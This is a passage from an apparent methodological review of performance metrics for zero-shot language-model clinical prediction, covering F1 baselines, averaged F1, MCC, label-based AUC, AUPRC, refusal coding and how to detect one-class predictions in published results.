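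This baseline rises quickly with prevalence:

| Prevalence | F1 of always "yes" |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02 |
| 10% | 0.18 |
| 30% | 0.46 |
| 50% | 0.67 |
| 90% | 0.95 |

In the cohort, always answering "yes" gives an F1 of 0.182, while the cautious model's F1 is 0.076. A classifier that flags so few patients would score below 0.182 even with perfect precision. When precision is 1, F1 is 2 × recall / (1 + recall), which is the formula for always answering "yes" with recall in place of prevalence. A classifier with perfect precision therefore has to find more than 10% of the deaths to beat one that always answers "yes".

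If researchers choose a threshold by maximising F1 and the classifier's scores are useless, the best choice on average is to label everyone positive. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) shows this for a classifier that gives every case the same score and so picks its positives at random. If there are a actual positives, p is the proportion of cases that are positive, and the classifier flags c cases, the expected F1 is 2cp / (a + c), which always increases with c. With 100 positives among 1,000 patients, flagging 5 patients at random gives an expected F1 of about 0.01, flagging 500 gives 0.17, and flagging all 1,000 gives 0.18.

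An F1 of 0.6 could be good or worthless, depending on prevalence. In the kidney-failure study, where half the patients died, the percentages reported for GPT-4o imply an F1 of about 0.66, the same as answering "yes" for every patient.

Lipton and colleagues also proved that, for calibrated scores, the threshold that maximises F1 is half of the maximum F1. The calibrated model described earlier, which gave 200 patients a risk of 42% and the rest 2%, reaches its maximum F1, 0.56, when it flags those 200. The best threshold for F1 is therefore 0.28, well below 0.5.

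Under that rule, the threshold for one patient depends on the probabilities of everyone else in the group. Lipton and colleagues give the example of a case with a probability of 10%. It should get a positive label if all the other cases have lower probabilities, but not if they all have probabilities of 50%, because the threshold is then about one third. A doctor would have trouble explaining to a patient why the same risk led to treatment last month but not this month.

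### How averaging hides the missed class

F1 has a different value for each class. For "always no", it is 0 for deaths and 0.947 for survivors. Papers often report some average of the two, sometimes without saying which. The same 1,000 "no" answers can therefore have any of these F1 scores:

| Reported as | F1 of always "no" |
|---|---|
| F1 for deaths | 0 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.474 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.853 |
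| Micro-F1 | 0.900 |
| F1 for survivors | 0.947 |

Macro-F1 gives both classes equal weight. If p is the outcome's prevalence, a model that always predicts "no" has a macro-F1 of (1 − p) / (2 − p). This value approaches 0.5 from below as the outcome gets rarer. Such a model can score 0.47 with an F1 of 0.94 for the negative class and 0 for the positive class, but readers could mistake this for the score of a mediocre model that recognises both classes about half the time.

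Weighted F1 is the average of the classes' F1 scores, weighted by each class's share of the patients. Deaths make up 10% of the cohort, so an F1 of 0 for deaths can lower the weighted score by at most 0.1. The useful classifier's weighted F1 is 0.825, lower than the 0.853 of "always no". Weighted F1 therefore has much the same fault as accuracy, although many readers will assume it corrects that fault. Micro-F1 adds up the true positives and errors of all classes before calculating a single score, and it equals accuracy when every patient gets exactly one label.

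Averages can also hide poor performance on one class when there are more than two classes. In a three-class example from Baygin and colleagues, the smallest class had an F1 of 0.444, but the weighted F1 was 0.888 because 800 of the 1,000 cases belonged to the largest class. The macro F1 was 0.707.

F1 for a single class depends on which class the researchers call positive. Baygin and colleagues calculated it both ways for one set of predictions, with 50 cases in one class and 950 in the other. F1 was 0.727 when the small class was positive and 0.984 when the large one was. A paper on predicting death could report a high F1 just because it treats survival as the positive class.

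### Balanced accuracy and the Matthews correlation

A model that gives the same answer for every case has a recall of 1 and a specificity of 0, or the reverse, so its balanced accuracy is exactly 0.5 at any prevalence. The cautious model's balanced accuracy is 0.519, close to that of a constant answer.

The Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, is the ordinary correlation between labels and outcomes when both are coded as 0 or 1:

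MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(FN + TN)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)]

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) runs from −1 to 1, and labels unrelated to the outcome give a value around 0. For the useful classifier, the numerator is 70 × 720 − 180 × 30 = 45,000 and the denominator is about 129,900, so the MCC is 0.346. A constant answer makes one of the bracketed sums in the denominator zero, which leaves MCC undefined. According to Baygin and colleagues, scikit-learn returns 0 in that case, which is sensible because a constant answer contains no information about the patient.

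The cautious model has an MCC of 0.165, nearly half that of the useful classifier, although it finds only 4 deaths against 70. An equivalent formula shows why. When the labels are better than chance:

MCC = √[(recall + specificity − 1) × (precision + NPV − 1)]

NPV, the negative predictive value, is the share of "no" answers that are correct. For the cautious model, the first bracket is only 0.039, but the second is 0.704 because the model's precision is high. For the useful classifier, the brackets are 0.5 and 0.24. A few flags that are correct by chance can therefore raise MCC considerably. If all five flagged patients had died, the cautious model's MCC would have been 0.21.

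### AUC calculated from bare labels

Some papers report an AUC for a model that only answered "yes" or "no". Software calculates it by treating "yes" as a score of 1 and "no" as 0. The calculation is valid, but it doesn't measure how well the model ranks patients who received the same answer.

Muschelli (2019), in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*, derived what it does measure. Take one patient who dies and one who survives, both at random, and write r for recall and s for specificity:

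- The patient who dies gets "yes" and the survivor gets "no" with probability r × s. This pair is in the right order.
- Both get "yes" with probability r × (1 − s), and both get "no" with probability (1 − r) × s. These pairs are tied and count half.
- The remaining pairs are in the wrong order and count nothing.

Adding these up gives:

AUC = rs + ½[r(1 − s) + (1 − r)s] = (r + s) / 2

AUC calculated from predicted labels alone therefore equals balanced accuracy. It is 0.5 for a model that gives every patient the same label, whichever label that is, 0.519 for the cautious model and 0.75 for the useful one. A reported AUC of 0.52 from labels could mean that the model's scores contain no useful information about the patients' outcomes, or that the scores rank patients well but nearly all fall on the same side of the threshold.

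Software usually counts ties as half. In a test with 169 cases, Muschelli obtained an AUC of 0.604 from several R packages, scikit-learn, SAS and Stata's roctab command. Another Stata command, rocreg, gave 0.364 for the same data because it counted ties as zero, which reduces the formula to r × s. By that definition, "always no" has an AUC of 0, the same as a model that ranks every pair backwards.

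AUC can be very different when calculated from scores rather than labels. The calibrated model whose predicted risks never exceed 42% has an AUC of 0.86 from its scores and 0.50 from its labels at a threshold of 0.5. Both figures are correct, but only the first shows that lowering the threshold would help.

The difference also distorts comparisons between models. Suppose the useful classifier's labels come from scores that are normally distributed with equal variance in patients who die and in patients who survive. If the labels have a recall of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.80, the scores would have an AUC of about 0.83. A paper that calculated AUC from a language model's labels but from a trained model's scores might report 0.75 for the language model and 0.83 for the trained model, even if the two were equally good.

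### The area under the precision-recall curve

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall as the threshold falls and the model flags more patients. The area under it, AUPRC, is usually calculated as average precision:

average precision = sum over thresholds of (increase in recall) × precision

The calibrated model has only two distinct scores, so the calculation is short. Flagging the 200 high-risk patients gives a recall of 0.84 and a precision of 0.42. Lowering the threshold further flags everyone, which adds 0.16 to recall at a precision of 0.10:

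average precision = 0.84 × 0.42 + 0.16 × 0.10 = 0.37

The chance baseline for AUPRC is the prevalence, which is 0.10 here, so an AUPRC of 0.37 is good, although an AUC of 0.37 would be worse than chance. In the TRIAGE study's data, about 13% of patients died, so Qwen3-14B's AUPRC of 19% with the standard reasoning prompt was a modest improvement on chance. In small samples, random rankings score slightly above the prevalence on average.

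AUPRC also depends on how the software joins the points on the curve, especially when there are few distinct scores. Some programs draw straight lines between the points, starting from a precision of 1 at zero recall. For the calibrated model, this gives an area of 0.64 instead of 0.37. A model that gave every patient the same score would get 0.55, even though it had not ranked the patients at all. Baygin and colleagues found a similar gap in a simulated test set. With continuous scores, average precision was 0.354 and the straight-line area was 0.353. After the scores were rounded to seven distinct values, average precision was 0.230 and the straight-line area was 0.412. Language models that state risks in words use few distinct values, so researchers should report average precision for these scores.

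AUPRC changes with prevalence even if the model separates patients equally well. Baygin and colleagues kept the distribution of scores in each class fixed and lowered the prevalence from 50% to 1%. AUC stayed at 0.866, while average precision fell from 0.884 to 0.354. *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* (Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues, 2024) reports the same pattern in simulations of three classifiers at three prevalences. Richardson and colleagues also tried subtracting the prevalence from AUPRC, dividing by it and rescaling the result. None of these corrections removed the dependence, because prevalence affects good and bad classifiers by different amounts. An AUPRC from a hospital where 4% of patients return is therefore not directly comparable with one from a hospital where 16% do.

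### The dispute over metrics for rare outcomes

Researchers disagree about which of these measures to use when an outcome is rare. Part of the disagreement is about AUC, often called AUROC in this literature. It is the area under the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate (1 − specificity).

The usual argument for precision-recall curves, as *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) puts it, is that a small false positive rate can still mean many false positives if negatives greatly outnumber positives. For example, Baygin and colleagues' screening model had a false positive rate of only 5%, but it produced 495 false alarms alongside 80 correct flags. A ward that had to act on all 575 flags might reasonably care more about the 14% precision than about a good ROC curve.

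*VAE-Inf* (2026) says that AUROC can mislead under severe imbalance because the abundant negatives may dominate it. *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) makes a weaker form of this argument. It reports both AUROC and average precision because average precision describes the highest-ranked patients and can expose low precision that AUROC does not reveal. That argument is easier to defend because it does not depend on AUROC being misleading.

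Richardson and colleagues reply that imbalance does not inflate AUROC, which stayed constant in their simulations. They argue that an ROC curve estimates how well a classifier separates the classes, while a precision-recall curve describes its performance at one particular prevalence. In their example, a classifier's precision fell from 0.87 with nine negatives per positive to 0.39 with 99, while its recall and false positive rate stayed the same.

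McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, go further and show mathematically how the two areas differ. For scores without ties, where each average is over thresholds set at the scores of patients with the outcome:

AUROC = 1 − average of (false positive rate)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − p) × average of (false positive rate / share of patients flagged)

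Dividing by the share flagged gives more weight to errors near the top of the ranking, where the model has flagged few patients. Suppose a model ranks six patients from highest to lowest risk, and D marks those who die and S those who survive:

| Ranking | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| S D S S D S | 0.500 | 0.45 |
| Top error corrected: D S S S D S | 0.625 | 0.70 |
| Lower error corrected: S D S D S S | 0.625 | 0.50 |

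Each correction swaps two neighbouring patients and raises AUROC by the same amount, but correcting the top error raises AUPRC five times as much as correcting the lower one. McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between AUROC and AUPRC should depend on how people will use the model, not on how rare the outcome is. They recommend AUPRC when false positives are expensive and only the top of the list matters, as when chemists choose a few molecules for costly experiments. For screening, where a missed case is the worst error, they recommend AUROC, which gives no extra weight to the low-ranked cases that a screening programme is likely to miss but doesn't discount them either.

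They also warn that choosing models by AUPRC can favour groups in which the outcome is more common, because members of those groups tend to have the highest scores. In a simulation of two groups with prevalences of 5% and 1%, improving AUPRC mainly helped the higher-prevalence group, and in one version the ranking within the other group got worse. Results on four real datasets were mixed where the groups had similar prevalences, but the bias grew as the prevalences diverged. In a hospital where younger patients rarely die, a model chosen by AUPRC might therefore rank those patients poorly.

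The belief that AUPRC is better for rare outcomes seems to have spread with little checking. McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers using a language model and found 424 that made the claim. Of these, 167 cited nothing for it, and another 135 cited only papers that did not make it. The most commonly cited source was a 2006 paper in which Davis and Goadrich argued that precision-recall curves could be more informative under imbalance, but not that the area under them should replace AUROC. Richardson and colleagues trace the belief to the same paper. The number of papers repeating the claim is therefore weak evidence for it, although these findings don't refute it.

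*The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC* (Chicco and Jurman, 2023) raises a different objection to AUROC, that it includes thresholds at which recall and specificity are too low to be useful and does not measure precision or NPV. *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score* (Chicco and Jurman, 2020) had already argued for MCC over accuracy and F1 because MCC is high only if a classifier does well in all four cells of the confusion matrix. F1 omits true negatives. *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy* (Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman, 2021) extended the argument to balanced accuracy.

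The screening model has a balanced accuracy of 0.875 but an MCC of only 0.321. The 495 false alarms lower balanced accuracy very little because they are just 5% of the people without the condition. But they greatly outnumber the 80 correct flags, so precision is low, which reduces MCC. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), a study of early oesophageal cancer, also warns that balanced accuracy can overestimate clinical usefulness. *SoftMCC* (2026) notes that in recent empirical studies of imbalanced data, MCC and precision-recall summaries were often more reliable than accuracy or AUROC alone.

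But MCC, like AUPRC, changes with prevalence. When Baygin and colleagues held recall at 0.80 and specificity at 0.90 and lowered prevalence from 50% to 0.1%, MCC fell from 0.704 to 0.074, while balanced accuracy stayed at 0.850. MCC can also be a poor guide to choosing a threshold for extremely rare events. In simulations with prevalences from 1% down to one in a million, *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (2025) found that the threshold that maximised MCC ranged from 0.53 to 0.99 for one model. Most hospital outcomes are far more common, so this problem may be milder in practice.

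Van Calster and colleagues judge metrics by their use in medical decisions and reject much of the case for special metrics. They see no reason to call AUROC misleading when an outcome is rare. They argue that how common an outcome is has no bearing on how harmful each error is, and that measures of ranking are not supposed to account for harm. They criticise AUPRC and F1 for ignoring true negatives, which matter in medicine because they are people who avoid unnecessary treatment. They also find MCC hard to interpret.

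A performance measure is "proper" if no wrong set of probabilities can score better than the correct ones on average. Accuracy is not proper at most thresholds. Suppose doctors want to treat anyone with a risk of at least 10%. The calibrated model flags 200 patients at that threshold and has an accuracy of 86.8%. Dividing all its risks by 100 would make them wrong but raise accuracy to 90%, because every patient would fall below the threshold and the model would predict only one class.

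Van Calster and colleagues tested a model on real ovarian tumour data. The model had underestimated the risk of cancer, but correcting its probabilities made most of the summary classification measures worse at the recommended threshold of 10%. The published version of their review, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), assesses 32 measures against two criteria. The first is that a measure's expected value should be best when the model's probabilities are correct. The second is that a measure should either describe statistical performance alone or take proper account of the harm from each kind of error. F1 is the only measure that fails both. The review recommends AUROC, a calibration plot, a plot of the predicted risks for patients with and without the outcome, and a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit.

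*Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) goes further and rejects the ROC curve as a guide to treatment. It argues that recall and the false positive rate start from the patient's outcome, which a doctor doesn't yet know. The doctor needs to know how likely a patient with a given prediction is to have the disease. Van Calster and colleagues agree that precision and NPV are more relevant to the doctor for this reason. They still use AUROC, but only to measure how well the model separates patients with the disease from those without it.

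AUROC and AUPRC both ignore the threshold, so neither can show that a prompted language model gave every patient the same label. Recall and specificity together can, as can balanced accuracy. The dispute over AUROC and AUPRC mostly matters later, once scores are available. AUROC is then better for deciding whether a new threshold could help, because its baseline is 0.5 in every cohort. Average precision is more useful to a nurse who can phone only the highest-risk patients, provided the paper also reports the prevalence.

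## How to detect one-class prediction in raw outputs or a published table

One-class prediction is easy to find in a model's raw outputs and often possible to find in a published results table. A sensible order for the checks, starting with the cheapest, is:

1. Count how many patients got each label.
2. Compare the predicted-positive rate with the prevalence.
3. Compare every metric with what a constant "yes" and a constant "no" would score on the same patients.
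4. Plot the scores separately for patients with and without the outcome.
5. Send the model an empty record and some altered ones, and see whether its answer changes.
6. Find out how the researchers coded refusals and unreadable answers.

### Counting the labels

A researcher can count the predicted labels after the first 50 patients, if the patients are in random order. If all 50 get the same label, the model probably gives the other label to fewer than 6% of patients. In a cohort where 10% die, a perfect classifier would have only a 0.5% chance of answering "no" 50 times in a row, so it is worth stopping before paying for the rest of the run.

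The count also limits recall, which cannot exceed 5% if the model flags five patients and 100 die.

Comparing the predicted-positive rate with the prevalence is most informative when the model labels nearly all patients, or hardly any, as positive. A gap between the two rates can be acceptable. The useful classifier in the earlier cohort flagged 250 patients to find 70 of the 100 deaths, and a hospital might accept that. A model can also match the prevalence without being useful, for example by flagging a tenth of the patients at random when the prevalence is 10%.

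### Comparing a table with both constant baselines

*ClinicalBench* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compared 22 language models with 11 conventional machine-learning models at predicting death in hospital, readmission within two weeks and length of stay. It used MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, two databases from the same Boston hospital. The language models are now old and most were small, so the results are weak evidence about current models. But the tables include both constant baselines, labelled "Majority" and "Minority", and an appendix gives the confusion matrices, so readers can check whether a model predicted only one class.

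These are some of the results for readmission on MIMIC-III. The F1 and AUROC figures are averages of five runs, and the last column comes from the confusion matrices:

| Classifier | F1 (%) | AUROC (%) | Patients labelled "yes", of 1,079 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 0.00 | 50.00 | 0 |
| Always "yes" | 13.64 | 50.00 | 1,079 |
| Llama3-8B | 13.64 | 43.00 | 1,079 |
| Vicuna-v1.5-7B | 13.64 | 39.51 | 1,079 |
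| Meditron-7B | 13.64 | 44.93 | 1,079 |
| Medllama3-8B | 13.64 | 49.80 | 1,079 |
| InternLM2.5-7B | 0.00 | 45.84 | 0 |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.14 | 44.04 | 15 |
| XGBoost (trained) | 19.92 | 69.24 | 459 |

Four language models have exactly the F1 of a classifier that always answers "yes", and InternLM2.5-7B has the F1 of one that always answers "no". A matching F1 strongly suggests one-class prediction but does not prove it, since a model that correctly flagged 50 of the 79 readmissions and wrongly flagged 604 other patients would also score 13.64%. The confusion matrices show that the four models did answer "yes" for every patient.

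The baseline also gives away the prevalence, even if a paper doesn't report it. The F1 of a constant "yes" is 2p / (1 + p), so:

p = F1 / (2 − F1)

When a model predicts "yes" for every patient, the outcome's prevalence equals F1 / (2 − F1). For readmission, a constant "yes" has an F1 of 13.64%, so the prevalence is 0.1364 / 1.8636, or 7.3%. For death in hospital, the F1 is 20.88%, so the prevalence is 0.2088 / 1.7912, or 11.7%. The confusion matrices give the same rates, with 79 readmissions among 1,079 patients and 600 deaths among 5,146.

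Llama3-8B answered "yes" to readmission for all 1,079 patients, and InternLM2.5-7B answered "no" for all of them, although both had the same records and the same question. The rarity of readmission therefore cannot explain both results. Llama3-8B's F1 was almost 14 percentage points higher, even though neither model distinguished between patients. The best of the 15 language models in the main comparison had an F1 of 13.72%, just 0.08 points above what a model would get by answering "yes" for every patient.

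On MIMIC-IV, 14.2% of patients were readmitted, which raises the F1 of answering "yes" for every patient to 24.92%. Vicuna, Meditron-7B and Medllama3-8B again scored exactly 24.92%. Their F1 nearly doubled only because readmission was more common.

If there are more than two classes, the table needs a baseline for each one, showing the score from always predicting that class. For length of stay on MIMIC-III, always predicting the most common class (less than a week) gives a macro-F1 of 23.37%, and always predicting the rarest (more than two weeks) gives 10.72%. BioMedGPT-7B scored 14.11% because it put all 4,445 patients in the middle class, one to two weeks. Comparing its score with only the other two baselines would miss the one-class prediction.

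### Looking at the scores

Meditron-7B also predicted that every MIMIC-III patient would die in hospital. Its F1 was 20.88%, the same as always answering "yes" would give, but its AUROC was 77.26%. On MIMIC-IV, it predicted death for all 5,768 patients, of whom 200 died, and its AUROC was 91.95%.

An AUROC calculated from identical labels would be exactly 50%, so these figures must come from scores. The scores ranked most of the patients who died above most of the survivors, but all of them fell on the "yes" side of the threshold. The prompt may have contributed, since it asked whether the patient would die "because of the above situation" and set no time limit. (The AUROCs may also be flattering. The records included diagnoses and procedures from the whole stay, some of which staff may have entered when the patient was already dying.)

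For readmission on MIMIC-III, all 15 language models had an AUROC below 50%, so moving the threshold would not have helped. With only 79 readmissions, a model with no predictive ability would usually have an AUROC between 43% and 57%. Vicuna's 39.51% suggests that it had a slight tendency to rank readmitted patients as lower risk than the others.

A researcher with the raw scores can distinguish a misplaced threshold from uninformative scores by plotting histograms for patients with and without the outcome on the same log-odds axis and marking the threshold. If the histograms are clearly separated but fall on the same side of the threshold, the threshold is probably misplaced. If they overlap almost completely, the scores contain little information about the outcome.

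A reader who has only the published table can compare the AUROC with the average of recall and specificity. If the two match to the last decimal, the researchers may have calculated the AUROC from predicted labels. For Meditron-7B, the average is 50%, far below its AUROCs.

### Sending empty and altered records

A researcher can find a model's default answer by sending the usual prompt with "no information available" in place of the record. Zhao and colleagues used the same idea on GPT-3, with "N/A" as the input. If the outcome is rare, "no" is a reasonable guess about an unknown patient. The researcher can then check whether real records move the score away from that default.

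In a study of type 2 diabetes, *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing*, Chaturvedi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave Llama3.1-8B a nearly empty record containing only a patient's race, ethnicity or gender. The model sometimes rated Black, Hispanic and Asian patients as higher-risk than White patients, which fits US figures, but its explanations contradicted each other. Women had a lower risk than men in one explanation and a higher risk in another. A single demographic detail can therefore influence the default answer, so the empty record should leave out age, race and gender too.

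To test whether a model reads patient records properly, the researcher has to change the contents of the records rather than swap whole records between patients. If each request contains one patient and the model always gives the same answer to the same text, swapping records only swaps the patients' scores. The researcher could do the same by shuffling the saved scores, and the AUC would fall to about 0.5 whether or not the model had read the records properly.

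*LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) did this with triage cases. Jumbling a case or removing the chief complaint (the main reason for the visit) changed how well every model's ratings agreed with the reference ratings. Removing any of three other portions barely changed the agreement. A model can therefore pass the empty-record test by reacting to one line and ignoring most of the rest, which is a good reason to remove one section at a time. The researcher should compare individual patients' scores as well as the overall result, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out.

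*ConfTriage* (2026), a study of whether lung nodules were malignant, shuffled the descriptions among the malignant nodules and reported mixed effects. Each malignant nodule still had features from other malignant nodules, so much of the link between description and diagnosis may have survived. Shuffling the descriptions across both malignant and benign nodules would have been a cleaner test.

Even if editing a record changes the model's answer, the model may not be using the record sensibly. *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry* found that irrelevant details could shift risk scores. The most informative edits are therefore those with a predictable effect. For example, adding a discharge to hospice should raise the predicted risk of death within 90 days, while changing the name of the ward should not change it.

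### Refusals and unreadable answers

Chen and colleagues also prompted models to answer, reflect briefly and answer again. On a sample of MIMIC-III patients, this lowered Gemma2-9B's F1 for death in hospital from 44.78% to 0.00%, so it correctly flagged no deaths. In the published example, the patient had sepsis, shock and liver necrosis. Gemma's output was 0, the code for survival, with the explanation "It is impossible to determine with certainty whether a patient will die". This is closer to a refusal than a prediction, but it is scored as a prediction of survival.

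Meditron-7B answered the same prompt with a list of the numbers 1 to 14 with nothing after them. Software that took the first digit as the answer would record a 1, a prediction of death. That may be why the model's F1 hardly changed, from 20.79% with the direct prompt to 20.47%.

Studies handle invalid answers differently. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) excluded them from F1 and reported their rate, which was at most 2.7% for any model. *It's All in the Way You Say It* (2026), on predicting high and low blood glucose, excluded responses that contained no valid glucose value. *BRIDGE* (2025), a benchmark of clinical text tasks, replaced invalid classifications with random labels.

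The choice can matter a great deal if the model refuses more often for the sickest patients. Suppose that it gives these answers in the cohort of 1,000:

| | "Yes" | "No" | Refused or unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 patients who die | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| 900 patients who survive | 160 | 670 | 70 |

The same answers then produce four sets of results:

| Treatment of the 100 unusable answers | Recall | Specificity | Precision |
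|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude them | 71% | 81% | 24% |
| Count them as "no" | 50% | 82% | 24% |
| Assign labels at random | 65% | 78% | 25% |
| Count them as "yes" | 80% | 74% | 26% |

Counting refusals as "no" creates 30 false negatives, but specificity rises slightly and precision stays the same, so a paper that reports only those two metrics would not reveal the missed cases. Excluding refusals inflates recall by leaving out patients the model did not assess. Counting them as "yes" makes sense if, in practice, a clinician would review every patient without a usable answer.

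The software that reads the answers can also introduce errors. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Language Models on Mental Illnesses* (2025) searched for the Arabic words for "yes" and "no" and marked a response as invalid if it contained both or neither. This rule is sensible, but it cannot recover an answer from the responses it marks as invalid. A cruder English search for the letters "no" would match "diagnosis". Reading 50 raw responses next to their recorded labels should catch most such mistakes.

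*How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?* (2026) avoided unreadable answers by supplying the start of the reply and comparing only the probabilities of the valid labels. This method gives every patient a label, even if the model would otherwise have refused to answer, so the total probability of the valid labels is also worth checking.

Readers of a published paper can check for missing patients by adding up the cells of the confusion matrix. The matrix for Yi-v1.5-9B's predictions of death on MIMIC-III includes only 5,114 of the 5,146 patients. The model's answers for the other 32, four of whom died, may have been unreadable. These patients are too few to make much difference here.

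### Rebuilding the counts from percentages

The type 2 diabetes study shows how much a reader can recover from a good results table, in this case one that gives precision and recall for patients both with and without diabetes. Chaturvedi and colleagues asked models to predict from earlier notes whether a patient would develop the disease, and removed notes written after the diagnosis. One test set, from a private hospital corpus, had 356 patients with diabetes and 356 without. The other, from MIMIC-IV, had 147 with and 144 without.

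On the hospital data, Llama3.2-1B had a recall of 3.09% and a precision of 39.29% for diabetes. The counts follow in a few steps:

1. True positives: 0.0309 × 356 = 11.
2. Patients flagged: 11 / 0.3929 = 28, so there were 17 false positives.
3. False negatives: 356 − 11 = 345.
4. True negatives: 356 − 17 = 339.

The published specificity, which the paper lists as recall for the group without diabetes, is a useful check. It is 95.22%, and 339 / 356 gives the same figure. Repeating the steps for the other zero-shot models gives:

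| Model | Test set | Cases found | False alarms | Predicted-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-1B | Hospital | 11 of 356 | 17 of 356 | 3.9% |
| Llama3.1-8B | Hospital | 192 of 356 | 142 of 356 | 46.9% |
| Llama3.2-1B | MIMIC-IV | 0 of 147 | 0 of 144 | 0% |
| Llama3.1-8B | MIMIC-IV | 40 of 147 | 25 of 144 | 22.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | MIMIC-IV | 27 of 147 | 12 of 144 | 13.4% |
| GPT-4o | MIMIC-IV | 34 of 147 | 11 of 144 | 15.5% |

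For diabetes, GPT-4o's precision of 75.6% is based on 45 flagged patients, and its recall of 23.1% means it missed 113 of the 147 cases. Its F1 is 35%, while answering "yes" for every patient would have scored 67%.

About half the patients in each test set had diabetes, and slightly more than half did on MIMIC-IV, so the models were not exploiting a rare outcome by answering "no". The results don't show whether they answered "no" so often because their predictions reflected the lower rate of diabetes in the general population or because they were biased toward the answer itself.

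The rebuilt counts also raise a question about the AUCs, which the paper describes as calculated from token probabilities. GPT-4o's AUC equals the average of its recall and specificity (57.75%), and so does DeepSeek-V3's (55.02%). This is always true of an AUC calculated from binary labels. The Llama models' figures do not match. The AUCs for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 therefore probably come from predicted labels, or from probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that they give the same result. In both cases, they are not comparable with the other models' AUCs.

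### Adjusting precision for prevalence

A precision of 75.6% in a test set where half the patients have diabetes does not carry over to ordinary screening. If recall and specificity stay the same, precision at a prevalence p is:

precision = p × recall / [p × recall + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)]

Chaturvedi and colleagues give the US prevalence of diabetes as about 11.6% and warn that their precision figures may be optimistic. At that prevalence, 1,160 of 10,000 people would have diabetes. GPT-4o would flag 23.1% of them (268), along with 7.6% of the 8,840 people without diabetes (675). Of the 943 people flagged, 268 would have diabetes, a precision of about 28%.

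The estimate is rough because the false alarm rate comes from only 11 patients. Its 95% Wilson interval is 4.3% to 13.2%, so precision could be anywhere from 41% down to 19%, even if the recall were exactly right.

Specificity might also change outside the test set. Chaturvedi and colleagues matched patients without diabetes to those with it by age, gender and race, but an ordinary population would include more young people, who might be easier to rule out. On the other hand, 11.6% is the share of people who have diabetes, while the relevant figure for screening is the share of undiagnosed patients who will later be diagnosed. That share is probably lower, which would reduce precision further.

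### When a paper gives too few figures

Accuracy and prevalence are not enough to reconstruct the confusion matrix. If 10% of patients died and accuracy is 90%, the number of true positives equals the number of false positives, but that number is unknown. Among 1,000 patients, it could be 0, if the model always predicts survival, or 100, if the model identifies every death.

If a paper reports accuracy, recall and specificity but not prevalence, the reader can calculate it:

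p = (accuracy − specificity) / (recall − specificity)

Calculating prevalence as (accuracy − specificity) / (recall − specificity) works well for one-class predictions because recall and specificity are far apart. For the model in the earlier cohort that almost always predicted the negative class, it gives (0.903 − 0.999) / (0.040 − 0.999), or 10%. The calculation fails when recall and specificity are close together. In an example from Baygin and colleagues, accuracy was 0.90, recall 0.91 and specificity 0.90, and rounding alone made every prevalence from 0% to 100% possible.

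Precision and recall are also not enough to calculate specificity unless the paper reports how many patients had the outcome and how many did not. A precision of 80% means one false alarm for every four correct flags, but those false alarms could be a small or large share of the patients without the outcome.

Rounding also limits how precisely a reader can recover the confusion matrix. Baygin and colleagues took a test set with 100 positives and 900 negatives and reported accuracy, recall and specificity. Nine confusion matrices fitted the figures when they were rounded to two decimal places, but only one did at four decimal places.

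Averages over several runs can be misleading. Qwen2-7B's F1 of 2.14% for readmission is an average of five runs. A reader who assumed it came from a single run would calculate at least 106 false alarms, but the published confusion matrix has 13 and gives an F1 of 4.26%.

Readers cannot recover the predicted labels if a paper reports only AUROC, AUPRC and prevalence, as the main results table in *REACT-LLM* does for each of seven outcomes.

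Software can test whether a set of reported scores is possible. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (2023) sets out the method, and *mlscorecheck* (2023) describes a package that searches for a confusion matrix that reproduces every reported score within rounding. The package needs the scores, their rounding precision and a description of the test data. A mismatch doesn't prove a mistake, but it is a reason to ask the researchers. When Baygin and colleagues entered averages from five test folds as if they came from one test set, the package flagged valid results as inconsistent.

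Many papers don't report enough for even this test. *The Prevalence of Errors in Machine Learning Experiments* (2019) tried to rebuild the confusion matrices behind 2,456 published results on predicting software defects, but 823 of them, about a third, had too little information.

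## What studies of zero-shot clinical prediction have found

Zero-shot models often rank patients well by their risk of death, but their yes-or-no predictions can be skewed towards either answer, and the same model can be skewed in opposite directions in different studies. GPT-4o predicted death for about nine in ten patients with kidney failure, although half of them survived. When asked which patients would develop diabetes, it identified fewer than a quarter of those who did.

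Yıldırım, Aykut and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether emergency patients with breathing problems should be sent home or admitted to hospital (*Evaluating GPT-4o for emergency disposition of complex respiratory cases with pulmonology consultation*, 2025). The more information they gave it, the more often it chose admission. Kuo, Chen and colleagues found that a newer model, GPT-5.3 Instant, predicted death too often after a brain haemorrhage (*Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models*, 2026). Frydman-Gani, Arias and colleagues had 11 open models look for psychiatric symptoms in Spanish notes, and the models reported many that the notes did not mention (*Generative Large Language Models for Psychiatric Concept Detection*, 2026).

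The table groups the main results by task. In the last column, "yes" means recall is well above specificity, and "no" means it is well below. An asterisk marks an AUC calculated from the labels alone.

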